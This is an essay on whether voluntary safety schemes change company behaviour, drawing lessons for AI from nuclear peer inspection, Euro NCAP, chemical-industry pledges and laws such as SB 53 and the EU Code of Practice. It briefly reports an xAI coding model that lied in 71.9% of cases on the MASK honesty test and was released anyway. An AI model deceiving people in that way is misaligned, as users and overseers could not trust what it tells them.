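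Euro NCAP's star ratings predict severe and fatal injuries in real crashes, but not minor ones. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, studied collisions between two cars and compared the injuries in each, which accounts for how violent the crash was. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. The ratings were not necessarily as accurate for individual models.

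Nobody has validated an AI rating by showing that developers with better grades later have fewer serious incidents.

Lie and Tingvall's result means the stars identify safer cars, but not that they caused manufacturers to build them. Avery says deaths among car occupants had fallen by 65% to 70% by 2015, around 20 years after the first ratings. This before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes. European law began to require new car designs to pass crash tests in 1998, only a year after the first ratings, and roads, speed enforcement and emergency medicine also improved.

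A change in Euro NCAP's scoring provides better evidence. Euro NCAP at first gave cars a separate score for pedestrian protection, which buyers could easily ignore. In 1997, 70% of the cars tested got two stars for this and the rest got one. Ten years later, 65% still got two stars and only 19% got three. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating, and the average pedestrian score rose from 16.8 points that year to 19.1 in 2010. Developing regulation may also have contributed to the rise, and this is only two years of data. Still, manufacturers seem to have tried harder once a poor pedestrian score could lower a car's overall rating.

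Euro NCAP also keeps making five stars harder to earn. According to Auto Express, Euro NCAP added a test in 2020 of the danger large cars pose to smaller ones, and since 2023 a full score has required technology that detects a child left in the car. A model can therefore lose its stars if its manufacturer stops improving it. The Fiat Punto had five stars in 2005 but got none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017.

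One weakness of the scheme is that a manufacturer can get a second, better rating for a car with an optional safety pack if it expects to fit the pack to at least 25% of the cars it sells. Up to three quarters of buyers could then own a car less safe than the one advertised.

### What could AI developers copy?

Peer inspection would be affordable. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million per nuclear site, far less than frontier developers spend on computing. Developers could lend engineers to a joint inspection team, which could share its grades privately with all the chief executives. There are so few frontier developers that each executive would know whose grade was worst.

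Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. A nuclear company can let a competitor's engineer into its plant because most plants use similar, well-known technology. According to the Hoover Institution, finance experts who discussed the model with James Ellis, a former head of INPO, saw competition, trade secrets, complexity and a lack of unity as barriers to copying it. AI developers have all these problems. They could reduce the problems of competition and trade secrets by using inspectors who do not work for a rival, or by limiting inspections to security and control, excluding training methods.

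A joint scheme should also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The National Commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards, also lobbied against regulation. People in the industry told the Commission that the Institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could meet. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power. If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning also lobbies for them, it may end up more like the Petroleum Institute.

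Euro NCAP's approach is easier to apply to released models than to developers. A tester can buy access to a model as an ordinary customer, publish the result and make the test harder every year.

The hardest feature to copy is that nuclear companies have to pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, all reactor owners share the excess up to a limit. Devanney, who runs a blog about nuclear power, argues that the companies created INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they shared this liability. Suppose 100 owners would each have to pay $100 million after an accident. Inspections that reduced the yearly chance of that accident by 1 percentage point would save each owner an average of $1 million a year, so it would be worth each owner paying up to that much for them.

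AI developers have no such arrangement, and one company's accident might bring its rivals new customers. They share a reputation, but that may not be enough. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear companies feared losing their whole industry because electricity can be made in other ways, while banks had no such fear because the economy depends on them. If businesses and governments come to depend more on AI, its developers will be more like banks in this respect.

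### Five conditions for force

The evidence from these two schemes and the weaker ones described earlier suggests five conditions for a scheme to change expensive behaviour:

- It measures results. Euro NCAP crashes the car, while the auditors of Responsible Care checked management systems.
- Somebody independent of the company does the checking. INPO's inspectors come from the industry, but they cannot inspect their own employer.
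- The standard rises as companies improve.
- A company can lose the recognition, and quickly.
- Somebody with money or authority acts on the result, such as an insurer, a large customer or a regulator.

No study has tested these conditions together. Flankova and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the general idea that stricter governance works better. But Responsible Care's outside audits made no measurable difference to emissions, so meeting one condition is not enough.

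xAI's safety framework shows what can happen when a company measures a result but judges itself. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit, much like the many buildings that just reached LEED Gold.

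The table applies the conditions to the main AI schemes, with the nuclear and car schemes for comparison.

| Scheme | Measures results? | Independent check? | Does the standard rise? | Can a company lose it? | Who acts on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, along with procedures | Partly, by peers from other companies | Yes | Yes, the grade can fall | The insurer, the regulator and fellow chief executives |
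| Euro NCAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Car buyers |
| AI Safety Index | Partly, but mostly documents and disclosures | Yes, but without access to internal records | Indicators change between editions | Yes | Nobody is committed to |
| Stanford's transparency index | No, only disclosure | Yes | Yes, sharply in 2025 | Yes | Possibly business customers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, management systems | Yes, but the company pays the auditor | Only when ISO revises it | Yes | Buyers who ask for it |
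| Seoul commitments | No | No | No, and several companies weakened their own | No procedure for removal | Nobody is committed to |
| White House accord | Not specified | Yes, but the company hires the auditor | Not specified | No announced penalty | The company's board |

Most AI schemes do worst in the last column. An organiser can make a test harder or hire better auditors, but it cannot make an insurer or regulator take notice. For frontier AI, large customers could provide some of the force. For example, a government could refuse to buy models from a developer that had not passed an outside inspection. Otherwise, the most obvious source is the law.

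### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both laws build on frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. A company that ignores its framework now risks a fine as well as damage to its reputation.

But the companies still write the frameworks. Gallagher, whose organisation, The Midas Project, campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, sees three gaps in these laws. They set few minimum standards for a framework, do not provide for independent checks that the company followed it, and do not stop the company from weakening it later.

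Such a law can also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking any one promise. With 20 precise promises, it should expect one violation a year, but with 4 it should expect one every five years, so its lawyers will prefer the shorter list.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, instead of submitting its more detailed voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but does not tie any binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. In Anthropic's defence, a company that wants to revise a detailed policy as it learns has a good reason not to make every line enforceable.

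SB 53's fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million in under half an hour. A public finding that it had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

Disputes over wording are another problem. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability under its own framework. Critics said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on the wrong goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

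### The European Code of Practice

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025 and sets out one way to meet those duties. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, and the European Commission has promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

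Most of the leading Western developers signed in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is weak evidence of good practice, since Mistral got an F in the AI Safety Index a year later and Meta did better.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. Two days before this power took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had described how its practices matched the Code. The prospect of enforcement may have encouraged OpenAI to publish this,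 but four months of enforcement is too short to judge whether the fines will change how companies develop models.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a binding minimum can become a ceiling, because companies aim for compliance and are not rewarded for doing more. A voluntary rating could work well alongside the law if it gave credit only for what the law does not require.

### Licensing the checkers

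Gallagher's preferred alternative comes from accounting. In the United States, an expert non-profit, not the companies being audited, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve them. These bodies would compete for business.

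Connecticut's 2026 pilot of independent verification organisations is an early test of a related idea, that outside specialist bodies should check AI systems. It could show whether verifiers stay strict when the companies they check can switch to another verifier. A state can encourage strictness by inspecting some of the same systems itself and removing verifiers that passed unsafe ones. The pilot will provide evidence about frontier developers only if they take part.

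### Do voluntary schemes forestall binding rules?

The most serious objection to voluntary schemes is that they can prevent better laws. A company can cite its pledge or certificate when legislators ask why they should not regulate it.

King and Lenox trace the chemical industry's American trade association back to 1872 and write that its original purpose was to protect members from harmful government regulation. The association created Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, more than a century later. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) cites a report that at least one member, Union Carbide, had used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

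Their paper also contains a mathematical model of how companies forestall regulation. First, companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a law. If they do, they and the companies compete to influence the government. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if companies do nothing, consumers can spend 30 on lobbying and get a law worth 100 to them, for a net gain of 70. If the companies instead voluntarily make cuts worth 75, lobbying could still raise the total to 103, but the consumers would have only 73 after paying 30, so they don't lobby. The companies avoid a law by offering less than it would have required, and the consumers are still better off than if they had lobbied for it.

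The threat of consumer lobbying has to be neither too weak nor too strong. If lobbying cost 110, consumers would never do it, and companies would have no reason to offer anything. If it cost almost nothing, companies would have to offer nearly as much as the law would require, and might prefer to oppose the law and risk losing. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that making lobbying too easy for consumers could leave both consumers and companies worse off.

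Companies seem to clean up voluntarily when they expect that the alternative is regulation. Data on 17 toxic chemicals, whose releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, give some support to this idea. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution itself led people to join.

This is a partial defence of voluntary schemes, but the model assumes that companies cannot reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because they have built them into their factories. That assumption does not hold for AI developers, who can rewrite a safety framework in an afternoon. Several have already weakened their promises to pause. If the companies in the example reduced their offer from 75 to 40 after the public had lost interest, consumers would be worse off than if they had lobbied at the start. The model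 also assumes that consumers can see what companies have done, which is often untrue of AI.

Voluntary schemes have sometimes replaced rules and then failed. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. The National Commission describes another case, in which electricity companies opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

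Something similar may be happening in AI. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, opponents blocked a US bill for mandatory reviews. The accord gave them an argument they would not otherwise have had, but the timing does not prove that it was responsible, since Congress was already at an impasse.

### Voluntary practice can become law

Supporters of voluntary schemes can reply that legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the clearest examples in AI. Before 2023, developers had no safety frameworks for legislators to copy. By the time California passed SB 53, about a dozen companies had published one, so they could hardly argue that doing so was impossible.

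In an older example from the nuclear industry, INPO's training academy was already accrediting companies' training programmes, and the NRC relied on this voluntary system instead of writing its own rule. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued one in 1993. The industry's board still accredits the programmes, and the NRC recognises that the board's standards meet the rule. The voluntary scheme therefore delayed a binding rule for a few years, but it also made the rule easier to carry out.

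The oil industry's voluntary standard took longer to become binding. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice for managing offshore safety. It then spent years opposing the US government's efforts to make such systems compulsory, although many of its member companies already used them in the North Sea. The government wrote the recommended practice into its rules in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

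These cases suggest that a voluntary practice is more useful as a draft of a law than as a substitute for one. How long it takes to become law depends on whether a court, a legislature or an accident forces the change. The quality of the practice also matters, because a law that copies a weak standard will be weak too. The National Commission found that American offshore regulation had this problem for years, because the regulator had based many of its rules on the Petroleum Institute's standards.
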